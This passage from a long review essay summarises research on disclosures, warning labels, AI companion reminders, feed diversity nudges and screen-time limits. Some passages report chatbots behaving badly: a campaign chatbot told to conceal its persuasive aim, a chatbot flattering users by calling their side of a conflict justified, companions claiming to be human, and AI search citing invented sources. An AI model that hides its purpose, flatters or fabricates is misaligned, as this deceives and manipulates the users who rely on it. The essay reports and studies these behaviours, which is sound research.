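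People who saw the instructions argued back more in their heads and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them. They wrote slightly more messages than people who saw no disclosure, so they hadn't lost interest in the conversation. But everyone had to complete at least two rounds, so the experiment can't show how many would have refused to talk to such a chatbot at all.

It is unclear which part of the card mattered. Everyone already knew that a campaign promoting the policy had sent the chatbot, so learning that it had been ordered to hide its goal may have put people on guard more than learning the goal itself. If so, a campaign with nothing to conceal might lose less influence. The effect could also fade once people have seen hundreds of such cards.

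A disclosure like this depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. Participants who saw the card thought worse of the campaign's methods and supported tougher penalties against it, so a real campaign would have good reason to keep its card vague. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising, which don't cover chatbots but do require advertisers to name the sponsor and explain how they use any personal data to target people.

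Users who discount a chatbot's accurate facts may end up with a less accurate view, so less persuasion isn't always better for them. Disclosure improves authenticity, because people who know that someone is trying to persuade them can decide how much weight to give an argument. The remaining 6.3 points at least came from persuasion that users knew about.

### Warnings about flattery

Warnings have been less successful against sycophancy. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated their behaviour as justified. One group saw no warning. The others had one of three banners above the chat throughout the conversation:

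- a statement that the chatbot was AI and not human
- a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong
- the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and wellbeing

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and their desire to use it again by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. But people remained about as certain that they had been in the right and became no more willing to make amends.

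The results don't rule out a small benefit, since the warnings could have reduced certainty by up to 0.2 standard deviations. The warnings might also help over time if people return less often to a chatbot they trust less. But people who see trust fall could easily conclude that the warning has worked, and Ibrahim and colleagues caution against this false sense of protection.

Warnings about slanted writing assistants also failed, so the success of the card about the campaign chatbot needs an explanation. The card may have worked because it was specific. It revealed which side the chatbot would take, while the flattery warnings described something that might happen, and people tend to think such things happen to others. Another possibility is that people find it easier to come up with counterarguments to a policy than to resist feeling understood. The flattery warnings did not change that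 feeling. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by showing people the instruction that tells the flattering chatbot to take their side.

### Nudges that work in plain sight

Some influences work even when people know about them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default option. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced people's choices.

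This suggests that designers can disclose helpful nudges without making them useless, but also that disclosure won't free users from unhelpful ones, such as autoplay. The experiment involved a single hypothetical choice, so it is only indirect evidence about habits that people repeat every evening.

### Explanations of feeds and answers

Facebook and TikTok offer users notes on why a post appeared in their feed. Wu and colleagues point out that these notes give only broad categories and don't show how much each piece of data counted or how the feed would change if the user changed a setting. A person who reads such a note may understand the feed slightly better but still be unable to do anything about it.

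Wu and colleagues built a mock-up of TikTok with more informative controls. Sliders let users adjust how much five kinds of data influenced the feed: demographics, searches, interactions, stated interests and friends' activity. An icon on each video showed which kind had most influenced its recommendation, so someone who turned up "interactions" could see how the feed changed. Another setting let users give more weight to either recent or older behaviour, and a diary recorded how their actions had changed the recommendations.

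The researchers interviewed 19 people, who said the features helped them understand and influence what they saw. But many people like a control when a researcher demonstrates it and then never open it at home. The mock-up also had no real algorithm behind it, so the study can't show whether the sliders would produce a feed people prefer.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommendation system that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the use of personal data to predict someone's interests. This gives users a real alternative, but they must find it and give up recommendations that fit their tastes. It is unclear how many Europeans use it. The closest evidence is from the experiment on X's algorithm, in which 24 percent of the American participants were using the chronological feed before it began. An option deep in the settings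 would probably attract a smaller share, because X offered the chronological feed prominently and the participants were willing to join a study about their feeds.

Low uptake wouldn't prove that the option had failed. The studies of Twitter and Facebook didn't find the chronological feed clearly better for users, so some people who stay with the personalised feed have made a sensible choice. Others have never thought about it, just as many people kept Bing after researchers made it their default search engine. Usage figures alone don't distinguish the two groups.

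Explanations of an AI's answers can make wrong answers more convincing. In a 2021 study, Gagan Bansal and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's advice. The advice helped, but adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. Links in AI search results can also raise people's trust, even when the sources are wrong or invented.

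Explanations can help people avoid relying on an AI's wrong answers when they make the answers easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 with experiments in which people solved mazes with help from an AI that sometimes made mistakes. People relied less on its wrong answers when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation let them check the answer quickly. Similarly, a summary that quotes the relevant sentence from each source should protect readers better than one that fluently explains the AI's reasoning. A patient who reads an AI's reasons for recommending a drug may still have no way to check the recommendation.

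People also differ in how much they can understand. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 older adults with cognitive impairment who used AI for health advice, memory training or company. They interviewed 31 of them directly and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. They identified five kinds of safeguard, including features that disclose risks and give users some control. The effects depended on how severe the impairment was, and some safeguards that helped people with severe impairment restricted those with mild impairment. Often, a system seemed safer only because the user took less part in decisions or a caregiver did more of the work. A warning that a caregiver has to read and act on may keep the user safe without helping the user make their own decisions.

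### Reminding users that a companion is not human

In New York, companion platforms must tell users at least once every three hours that the companion isn't a person and "is unable to feel human emotion". California passed a similar but narrower law in October 2025, focused on minors. The reasoning behind these laws is that people will depend less on a chatbot if they remember that it's an AI.

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study health and media, dispute in an opinion paper that telling users they are talking to an AI protects them. Interviewed by Higley (2026) for *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm*, Campos-Castillo argues that people who feel connected to chatbots already know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway.

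Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, a descriptive study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes work by Smith, Bradbury and Karney, who use "dual consciousness" to mean knowing that a chatbot can't care while feeling connected to it. Freire and colleagues compare the experience to seeing a face in a cloud while knowing that the cloud has no face.

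Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also think reminders could do harm. People often confide in a chatbot because they believe it won't judge them or gossip, as a person might. A reminder that it isn't human could encourage them to reveal more, which tends to strengthen attachment. Reminders could also upset people who have nobody else to talk to. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, describes one person who was distressed because the chatbot claimed to be real and they knew it wasn't. Campos-Castillo's most serious worry is that a reminder might strengthen a vulnerable user's wish to join the companion in its own world, which in rare cases could contribute to suicide.

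These harms are plausible but largely untested. The argument combines findings about human relationships with a few tragic cases in which the chatbot's role is unclear. The researchers making it don't reject reminders altogether. They expect less risk in less emotional conversations and want research on the best wording and timing, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

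There is also a reasonable case for reminders. Some people lose sight of what a companion is, such as the four users in Chen and Hiniker's interviews who thought theirs might exist beyond the digital world. Young children may never have understood what it is. If a companion claims to be human, a notice from the platform corrects the falsehood. For other users, a reminder would be more useful if it included something they didn't know. For example, Campos-Castillo mentions that companion platforms lack therapists' legal duties of confidentiality, and knowing this could well change what a person reveals.

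Experiments have tested something close to reminders, but not reminders themselves. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange answers to personal questions with an unseen partner for about 15 minutes. The partner's answers came from either an AI or a person, and the researchers separately varied whether students believed their partner was an AI or a person.

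Students who thought their partner was an AI wrote shorter answers and felt less close to it afterwards, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, than students who thought their partner was human. But their closeness still rose by about one point on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.2 points in the other group. When the questions were personal and students believed a person had written the answers, they felt closer to their partner if the answers actually came from the AI than if they came from a human.

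This is good evidence for requiring chatbots to identify themselves, because people who mistake an AI for a human may form a bond on a false basis. It is weak evidence for reminders, which go to people who already know they are talking to an AI. Ibrahim and colleagues' plain AI banner was closer to a reminder, since nearly everyone who opens a chatbot today knows what it is. The banner didn't change how understood or cared for people felt. But their participants had a single conversation and no existing bond, and Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems. A better test would randomly assign reminders to heavy users of AI companions and track their distress and dependence.

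### Opening data to researchers

Giving researchers access to a platform's data can protect users without requiring them to notice or do anything, because one good study can lead to a change that makes the platform safer for millions of people.

The data is hard to get. The Facebook and Instagram feed experiments relied on Meta's cooperation, while the researchers who studied X without its help had to measure use with survey questions. Publishing code isn't enough either, because Twitter's published weights showed how much each reaction counted but not what people saw as a result.

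The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request internal data from very large platforms to study risks to the public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. Even with good access, researchers can only report what they find. Someone still has to change the product, and a company that earns money from the feature they studied may not do so unless a regulator or court requires it.

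### Why knowing isn't the same as stopping

Disclosure is most useful when an influence depends on a false belief. A person who thinks they are chatting with a fellow voter, or that a neutral assistant has weighed up both sides, can reconsider once they learn the truth. Transparency supports authenticity by helping people judge whether they would still hold a view or pursue an interest if they knew where it came from. The bodybuilding fan can't judge this without knowing how the feed chose the videos. Disclosure doesn't guarantee that anything will change, as the people who read AI-labelled messages showed.

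People can have self-control problems without believing anything false. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a feed, users already know what a visit will be worth and still stay too long, so more information can't shorten the visit. A student who uses Instagram only because everyone else does may also understand the situation completely and have no better option.

Real people are less well informed than the users in the model, so information can still help them before they start. Someone who thinks they spend forty minutes a night on an app and learns that it is two hours may decide to delete it or set a limit. But once people are watching, they need something that makes stopping easier.

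## Whether diversity nudges widen what people see and think

Unlike an explanation of how a feed works, a diversity nudge changes the feed's contents or their order to show people a wider range of topics or views. It may be a new ranking, a new default or a prompt to look further.

A diversity nudge can change what people are offered without changing what they read, or change what they read without changing what they think. Suppose a news app starts putting one article a day by a columnist from the other side of politics on a reader's front page. The app now offers a wider range of views, but the reader takes in a wider range only if they open the articles. Their beliefs change only if an article persuades them of something, perhaps just that their opponents have reasons for their views. A reader who considers an article and rejects it may still hold a better-founded opinion than before,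 so a nudge that doesn't persuade hasn't necessarily failed.

### A rule for adding variety

In 1998, Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein published a simple rule called maximal marginal relevance. It builds a list one item at a time and gives each remaining candidate a score:

score = w × relevance − (1 − w) × similarity

Relevance is the user's predicted interest in the item. Similarity is how closely the item resembles the most similar item already on the list. The designer picks w, a number between 0 and 1, to set how much relevance counts.

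Suppose a video app has three places to fill for the bodybuilding fan, and w is 0.7. The workout video goes first because it has the highest relevance. The table shows the scores for second place, using invented numbers.

| Video | Relevance | Similarity to the workout video | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodybuilding diet | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.355 |
| Bodybuilding contest | 0.80 | 0.8 | 0.32 |
| Hiking | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
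| Cooking | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.32 |

The hiking video comes second. If the remaining videos are no more similar to it than to the workout video, their scores stay the same and the diet video comes third. With w at 1, bodybuilding videos would fill all three places. With w at 0.5, the list would be workout, hiking and cooking.

The rule guarantees variety only in what the app offers, since the fan can scroll past the hiking video. That variety also depends on how the designer measures similarity. A system that compares topics might treat a speech for gun control and a speech against it as near-duplicates and show only one.

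### Balancing search results

Epstein and colleagues used their mock search engine to test whether alerts or a balanced order could counter a biased ranking. Participants researched the two main candidates for prime minister in Britain's 2015 election. Without an alert, the biased ranking raised the number of people choosing the favoured candidate by 39 percent. A banner naming that candidate cut the increase to 22 percent. Adding a label to each result to show which candidate it favoured cut the increase to 14 percent. Only a ranking that alternated between pages favouring each candidate prevented the effect.

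Participants who saw the labels also clicked more on results halfway down the list, where the pages began to favour the other candidate. Like the card that revealed a campaign chatbot's instructions, the labels showed people which way they were being influenced.

Alternating results works even if users don't notice it, but someone must first decide which side each page supports, as four raters did for the experiment. The method suits an election between two candidates better than a question where nearly all the evidence supports one answer. Giving equal space to pages claiming that vaccines cause autism, for example, would leave readers worse informed.

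People can also narrow their results themselves by how they word a search. Leung and Urminsky (2025) ran 21 studies for *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*. When they asked people to write a search term on a set topic, between 9 and 34 percent of the terms leaned one way, as "caffeine health risks" does. These leanings were weakly related to people's existing beliefs. Few people seemed to do this on purpose. When participants chose a food or drink to research, 8 percent said they had worded their search to confirm what they believed.

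The wording of a search can affect what people think and do. Researchers told some Dutch students to search for the health benefits of caffeine and others to search for its risks. Afterwards, 52 percent of the first group and 36 percent of the second chose a caffeinated energy drink over a decaffeinated one to take home.

Asking users to correct for this themselves had limited success. In a small study, running a second search did not weaken the link between people's initial and final beliefs. In another, before searching, people considered how the opposite search term might have changed their view. This roughly halved the difference in beliefs between those who searched for benefits and those who searched for risks, from 1.67 to 0.87 points on a seven-point scale.

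Changing the results was more promising. In a study of how age affects thinking, 770 people used a search engine that showed either results for their own search terms or a mixture of positive and negative results. Those who saw the mixture ended up viewing ageing 0.6 points more favourably, and they found the results just as useful and relevant.

The effect was smaller in a study that measured beliefs about caffeine before and after the search. A one-point difference in people's initial beliefs predicted a 0.64-point difference afterwards when they used their own search terms, and a 0.55-point difference when everyone searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Broader results therefore slightly reduced the influence of earlier beliefs. The researchers didn't test whether people's new beliefs were more accurate, and they expect less change on topics where people hold strong views.

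### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

Politics on social media is a harder test. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, run with Meta, on 23,377 American users around the 2020 election. For three months, Facebook moved down all posts in some users' feeds from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share their politics. The table shows the sources of the posts people saw.

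| Source of posts | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

The share of like-minded posts fell by a third, but more of the posts that replaced them came from politically neutral sources than from opposing ones. People's responses to posts changed less than the mix of posts they saw. They clicked on and reacted to fewer like-minded posts in total, but to a larger share of those they saw. They also saw more opposing posts but reacted to a smaller share of them.

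Participants' attitudes did not measurably change. The researchers tested eight outcomes, including hostility towards the other party, extreme views and belief in false claims, and could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations.

One likely reason is that political posts made up only about 7 percent of the median user's Facebook feed. People with the changed feed saw about 51 fewer like-minded posts a day, so at that rate only three or four of the missing posts would have been political. Seeing fewer non-political posts from like-minded people is unlikely to change anyone's vote. The researchers also point out that removing like-minded posts might not undo the effects of years of seeing them. For ethical reasons, they didn't test whether showing people more such posts would increase polarisation.

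### News and videos from the other side

In an experiment with 37,492 American Facebook users, Levy (2019), *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested offering people opposing news instead of removing like-minded posts. Some received an offer to subscribe to four liberal outlets, such as MSNBC, and others to four conservative ones, such as Fox News. About half subscribed to at least one. They then visited the outlets' websites more, even when the outlets opposed their politics, so the nudge widened what people read as well as what they saw.

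After about two months, Levy asked participants to rate each party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Among people who took up the offer, opposing news made the gap between their ratings of the two parties about one degree smaller than matching news did. Part of that difference may come from matching news making people more hostile. These participants' opinions on political issues did not detectably change. Levy suggests that they learned why the other party holds its positions without agreeing with them. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021), the published version, reports the same pattern.

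On the video site built to resemble YouTube, balanced recommendations had even less effect. Liu and colleagues showed people a first video about gun control or the minimum wage, then let them choose up to four more, offering four options each time. In the balanced version, two of the options agreed with the previous video and two disagreed. In the slanted version, three agreed and one disagreed.

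The slanted version raised the share of videos people chose from their own side by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Over four choices, that is half a video or less, so it isn't surprising that opinions hardly moved. The few shifts that appeared were at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The videos could persuade people, since moderates' opinions depended on whether the first video was liberal or conservative. The null result is therefore better evidence about the effect of small changes in the mix of videos than about whether videos can persuade.

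Liu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudges led these users to watch more balanced news but did not detectably change their attitudes.

### Moving hostile posts down

Ranking posts by their tone has had clearer effects than ranking them by their source. In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of American users (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility towards the other party or support for political violence, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

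The study lasted ten days, feeds were changed for the last seven, and 1,256 people completed it. People whose feeds moved hostile posts far down felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than a comparison group. In a parallel experiment, people who saw extra hostile posts from their own side became 2.5 degrees colder. Each estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could be close to zero, but the result is more convincing because reducing and adding hostile posts had opposite effects. People who saw fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad while scrolling, though this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

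The change added no new viewpoints, so people can come to feel better about their opponents without seeing a wider range of opinions. A platform may therefore be able to reduce hostility without showing more diverse views.

A much longer experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), has since tested five new rankings on 9,386 American users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 election. Three of the rankings came from a competition among researchers. The table shows how each ranking affected polarisation, measured with feeling thermometers and questions about having friends in each party.

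| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning | No clear effect |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | No clear effect |
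| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | No clear effect |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt less warmly towards their own party. The researchers compare this with the gap's average growth of about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States in recent decades.

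The effect is small, and chance could have contributed to it. The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found effects on three. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropout was similar across the groups. But the estimates for all five rankings were in the same direction and agree with the results from X and from Levy's experiment. The true effect on a platform's users could also be larger, because the extension couldn't change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

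With the new rankings, participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but suggest that news can be upsetting and that the added posts may have displaced ones people valued. Wellbeing did not change, and neither did knowledge of current events, even among people whose feeds contained extra news.

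Companies might worry more about losing users' attention. When feeds were ranked to reduce hostility, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes.

### Narrow questions to chatbots

A chatbot usually gives one answer instead of ten links, so the wording of a question could matter even more. In 2024, Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao reported that people asked more one-sided questions when they researched a topic with a conversational search tool than with ordinary web search. A chatbot whose answers supported the user's opinion made this worse, and one whose answers opposed it did little to help.

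Leung and Urminsky tested how one-sided questions affect beliefs by showing people ChatGPT's answers to opposite prompts, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side, but the two groups of readers still differed by half a standard deviation in their beliefs about nuclear energy. With Google results for the same two phrases, the difference was 1.39 standard deviations. The two studies used different participants, so the comparison is only a rough sign that briefly mentioning the other side helps. The researchers used an early version of ChatGPT, and current assistants may handle leading questions better.

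They then built two chatbots that answered people's own questions about age and mental ability. They instructed one to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives in the same number of words. The 793 participants rated both equally useful, but those who got the broader answers viewed ageing about 0.6 points more favourably afterwards. This is close to the effect of broader search results on the same topic.

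A balanced chatbot may therefore work better than one that simply takes the opposite side, though no experiment here compared the two. Arguing against a person's view can change it when the argument addresses their reasons for holding it, as in the conversations that reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Assistants can also reduce diversity across a group while helping each member. In an experiment that Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published in 2024, about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with ideas from an AI model. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative and better written, especially when the writers were less creative, but these stories were also more alike. By contrast, personalised podcast recommendations on Spotify narrowed each person's listening while making listeners differ more from one another.

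A writer has little reason to give up a good idea because strangers have received similar ones. Encouraging writers to consider more options might not help if everyone gets the same ones. The assistant's maker could vary its suggestions between users, which an individual writer can't do.

### Choosing variety for other people

A company that broadens a feed makes a choice for its users, as does one that ranks posts by predicted clicks. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. Since no ranking is neutral, critics of diversity nudges need a reason beyond the fact that they influence people.

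The purpose of the nudge matters more. A search engine can show the benefits and risks of caffeine and leave the conclusion to the reader, but a feed may rank hostile posts lower to make people feel warmer towards their opponents. Many people would welcome that change, but others may think their anger is justified and useful. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that such designs raise serious ethical and political questions, and say they want to make conflict more constructive, not eliminate it.

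Secrecy would make the problem worse. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. They had agreed to take part in a study, but a platform could make the same change without telling anyone, which would come close to the covert influence Colburn objects to. Announcing the change would largely answer that objection, and the change might still have some effect, since people in Loewenstein's experiment still followed a default after learning about it.

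Rankings also differ in how much they override choices users have already made. Moving an angry post down leaves it in the feed for anyone who scrolls far enough. Replacing posts from accounts a person follows with posts from strangers interferes more with that person's choices. The two rankings that most worsened people's experiences both brought in posts from accounts they didn't follow.

In *Beyond Algorethics*, Machidon (2025) extends the worry about lost practice to feeds that maximise engagement, arguing that users may stop seeking out different perspectives. The paper has no experiments, but its argument would also apply to diversity nudges, since a reader who receives a balanced selection every day never has to look for one.

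Controls that users set themselves avoid much of this. In Leung and Urminsky's survey of 101 people, 84 percent were interested in using a "Search Broadly" button. Stated interest is weak evidence of later use, but the offer in Levy's experiment was real, and half of the participants accepted it.

Facebook's algorithm, however, was less likely to show people posts from an outlet they had subscribed to if the outlet opposed their politics. This was the main reason participants saw fewer posts from opposing outlets than from matching ones. Facebook could have widened these users' feeds without choosing any views for them by showing posts from all their subscriptions at the same rate.

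A control reaches only the people who use it, who may already have been curious about other views, while a broader default reaches everyone, including people who never open the settings and would have said no if asked. None of these experiments compared the two approaches. A platform could do so by letting some users turn on a broader feed and giving others that feed by default, with the option to turn it off.

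## Whether time limits and breaks work

Time limits and breaks are meant to help people leave a feed, which can be as hard with a varied feed as with a narrow one. Users can set limits for themselves, companies can make them the default, parents and schools can impose them on children, and governments can impose them on everyone below a certain age. Limits that people choose are commitment devices and usually support their autonomy. It is harder to justify imposing limits on people, especially if the limits don't work.

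### The digital addiction experiment

The best evidence on limits that adults set for themselves comes from the digital addiction experiment by Allcott and colleagues. In spring 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts that didn't mention phone use. Participants installed Phone Dashboard, an Android app that checked every five seconds which app was on the screen. The researchers focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. Their social media figures therefore include ordinary web browsing.

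The researchers randomly chose a quarter of participants to receive payments for using the six apps less. In a separate draw, they gave 60 percent of participants a tool for limiting their own use. The table shows results for the 1,933 people in the final analysis.

| | Payment | Optional limits |
|---|---|---|
| What people received | $2.50 for each hour they cut, for 3 weeks | A tool for capping daily time on any app, for 12 weeks |
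| Change in daily use of the six apps | −56 minutes (39%) | −22 minutes (16%) |
| Later effect | −19 minutes in the 3 weeks after payments ended, then −12 | −19 minutes in the last week, with limits still available |
| Daily time moved to other phone apps | None detected | 12 minutes |
| Wellbeing, in standard deviations | +0.09 | +0.04, possibly by chance |

The payments showed that app use is partly habitual. Four to six weeks after the money stopped, people who had received it still used the apps about 8 percent less than the others. They had predicted this lasting effect fairly accurately. They also knew about the payments three weeks in advance, and cutting down early would have made the money easier to earn. Yet in those weeks they reduced their use by only about 5 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. People seem to know that using an app today makes them want it more tomorrow,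 but not to act on that knowledge.

People's choices about the limits showed a self-control problem. Setting a limit was optional, but 89 percent of the people offered the tool set one at some point that was tight enough to have restricted their earlier use, and 78 percent still had such a limit in the last three weeks. When asked to choose between the tool and cash, they gave up an average of $4.20 to keep it for three weeks, which a person with perfect self-control would have no reason to do.

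People also underestimated their use of the apps over the following weeks by about 6 minutes a day. The researchers had told them their recent average just before they made their predictions, so ignorance of their own habits doesn't explain the mistake.

Total screen time fell by less than 22 minutes because people spent about half of the time they saved on other apps on the same phone, and may have spent a few more minutes on other devices. This isn't necessarily a failure, since people had been less likely to limit those other apps and may have valued them more.

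Both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than they intended. The small gains in wellbeing came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither the payments nor the limits had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

### From 22 minutes to 31 percent

The estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of use comes from a mathematical model that Allcott and colleagues fitted to these results. The model has two main parts. The first describes habit:

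s(next) = ρ(s + x)

Here *x* is current use, *s* is the stock of past use, and ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much past use carries over. A larger stock makes the apps more appealing.

The second part describes temptation. When people plan ahead, they value using the apps at u(x), but when the time comes, they act as if the value were u(x) + γx. If γ is zero, they use the apps as much as they planned. The larger γ is, the more they exceed their plan.

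The researchers assumed that the limits removed temptation entirely, so temptation directly accounts for 22 minutes of use a day. Habit then multiplies this effect, because extra use today increases demand later. In a simplified example where each extra minute leads to another 0.54 minutes later, the total is 22 + 12 + 6 + 3 and so on, or about 48 minutes. The full model also gives 48 minutes, which is 31 percent of people's use before the experiment.

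The 31 percent estimate is cautious because it assumes that limits removed all temptation, and the true share is higher if some remained. Given people's earlier habits, the limits they set would have cut their use by 53 minutes a day if they had kept to them, but people often extended their limits. However, some may have set limits because a survey had just encouraged them to, though this explanation is less convincing for those who kept their limits for 12 weeks.

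Allcott and colleagues estimate in a policy brief that this overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks. That is about $20 billion a year across American social media users, well below most estimates of what the platforms are worth to them.

### Would the limits work elsewhere?

The guided set-up probably explains much of the tool's success. Allcott and colleagues asked people in surveys how much they would ideally use each app, then encouraged them to enter that figure as a limit. Before the experiment, 23 percent had said they were moderately or very interested in setting limits, but 89 percent later did so. Most phones and large platforms already offer limits, but few people use them, partly because they are hidden in settings menus. The researchers expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect without the guidance.

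The sample and the date also matter. The experiment began during the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 percent of participants said they were using their phones more. TikTok wasn't among the six apps, and short videos have since become far more common on those six. Participants under 30 responded much like older ones, but the study included nobody under 18. Teenagers may have less self-control, or they may not yet have decided how much use is good for them and so have little reason to want a commitment device.

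### How hard a limit should be to override

A time limit that people can't extend can stop someone who has a good reason to continue, such as finishing a conversation with a friend in trouble, but a limit they can extend with a tap may not restrain anybody. The digital addiction experiment tested this trade-off. Phone Dashboard closed an app when someone reached their limit for it. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions, in which they could extend the limit immediately, after 2, 5 or 20 minutes, or not at all.

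A delay might help because temptation may fade quickly. Someone who reaches a 30-minute limit on Instagram wants the next video now. If any extension starts only after two minutes, they are deciding what to do slightly later, and their choice may be closer to the one they would have made in advance. They can still get back in if they need to.

The 16 percent reduction is an average across all five versions, so it doesn't show which one works best. In June 2026, Allcott and colleagues said their comparison of the versions was forthcoming. It could be very useful, because the limits built into iPhones and Android phones mostly let users keep using an app immediately after reaching the limit. About 4 percent of people with the tool permanently opted out of limits, and a strict version might drive away more people than it helps.

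### Limits that backfire

Weak limits can increase use. Nesi's *Are screen time limits backfiring?* describes ten experiments by Jackie Silverman, Shalena Srna and Jordan Etkin. In most of them, adults had five or six minutes to divide between something enjoyable, such as browsing Pinterest, and a dull typing task that paid. Some first chose a time after which a reminder about the enjoyable activity would appear. They usually spent at least as long on that activity as people without a reminder, and often longer. In one experiment, only 8 percent of participants realised that the limit had increased their time.

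The researchers attribute this to people treating a limit as a budget. Someone who allows themselves an hour of TikTok may feel free to use the whole hour, even if they would otherwise have stopped after forty minutes. But people randomly assigned to choose from very low limits did spend less time on the enjoyable activity than people with no limit.

The researchers also asked nearly 300 adults to use TikTok for two days, then set a limit with the app's own tool and use TikTok for two more days. The most popular limit was 60 minutes, though most people had been spending less than that. Only the 29 percent who chose the lowest setting, 40 minutes, cut their use. This part of the study had no comparison group, and the people who chose the lowest setting may have been keener to cut down.

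These results conflict less with those of Allcott and colleagues than they seem to. Phone Dashboard closed an app when its limit was reached, whereas the limits in Silverman and colleagues' experiments only triggered a reminder. Phone Dashboard's users had also set limits well below their usual use. A reminder set above someone's usual use won't appear before they would normally stop, and the limit may suggest that they have time left.

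### A pause before opening an app

Some tools act before a session starts, when people have less to give up. An app called one sec interrupts users as they open an app they have chosen to restrict. It shows a message, makes them wait briefly, and offers a button to close the app rather than continue.

In a six-week field experiment, 280 users of the app one sec backed out of opening restricted apps 36 percent of the time. By the end, they also tried to open those apps 37 percent less often than in the first week. Together, these changes cut actual openings by 57 percent. But everyone had installed one sec to reduce their use, and the experiment had no comparison group without it, so some of the fall may have come from their own determination.

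A separate online experiment with 500 people tested the three features one by one, using short social media videos. The button to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but the message inviting people to think had no effect. Many people may open an app out of habit and be content to leave if it takes one tap.

Other kinds of messages may still work. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* describes MindPhone, an app that asks people about their intentions when they unlock their phones. The app reduced habitual use over 14 days, especially among people who had reported more problems with their phone use.

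Haliburton, Grüning and Riedel followed users of the tool one sec for an average of 13.4 weeks and found that they tried to open restricted apps less and less often. When users took breaks from the tool, they overused their apps, but they recovered quickly after turning it back on. Riedel developed one sec, so independent research would be valuable. The results still suggest that people can benefit from a commitment device without using it all the time, provided they come back to it.

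Trials of other tools have also found larger effects on time than on how people feel. Wellspent, another app, lets users set limits for the social media apps they find most troublesome and shows a full-screen prompt when they reach a limit. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* reports a randomised trial in which people spent less time on those apps and had fewer problems with their smartphones overall. The trial found no clear improvement in problematic social media use or in people's confidence that they could control it.

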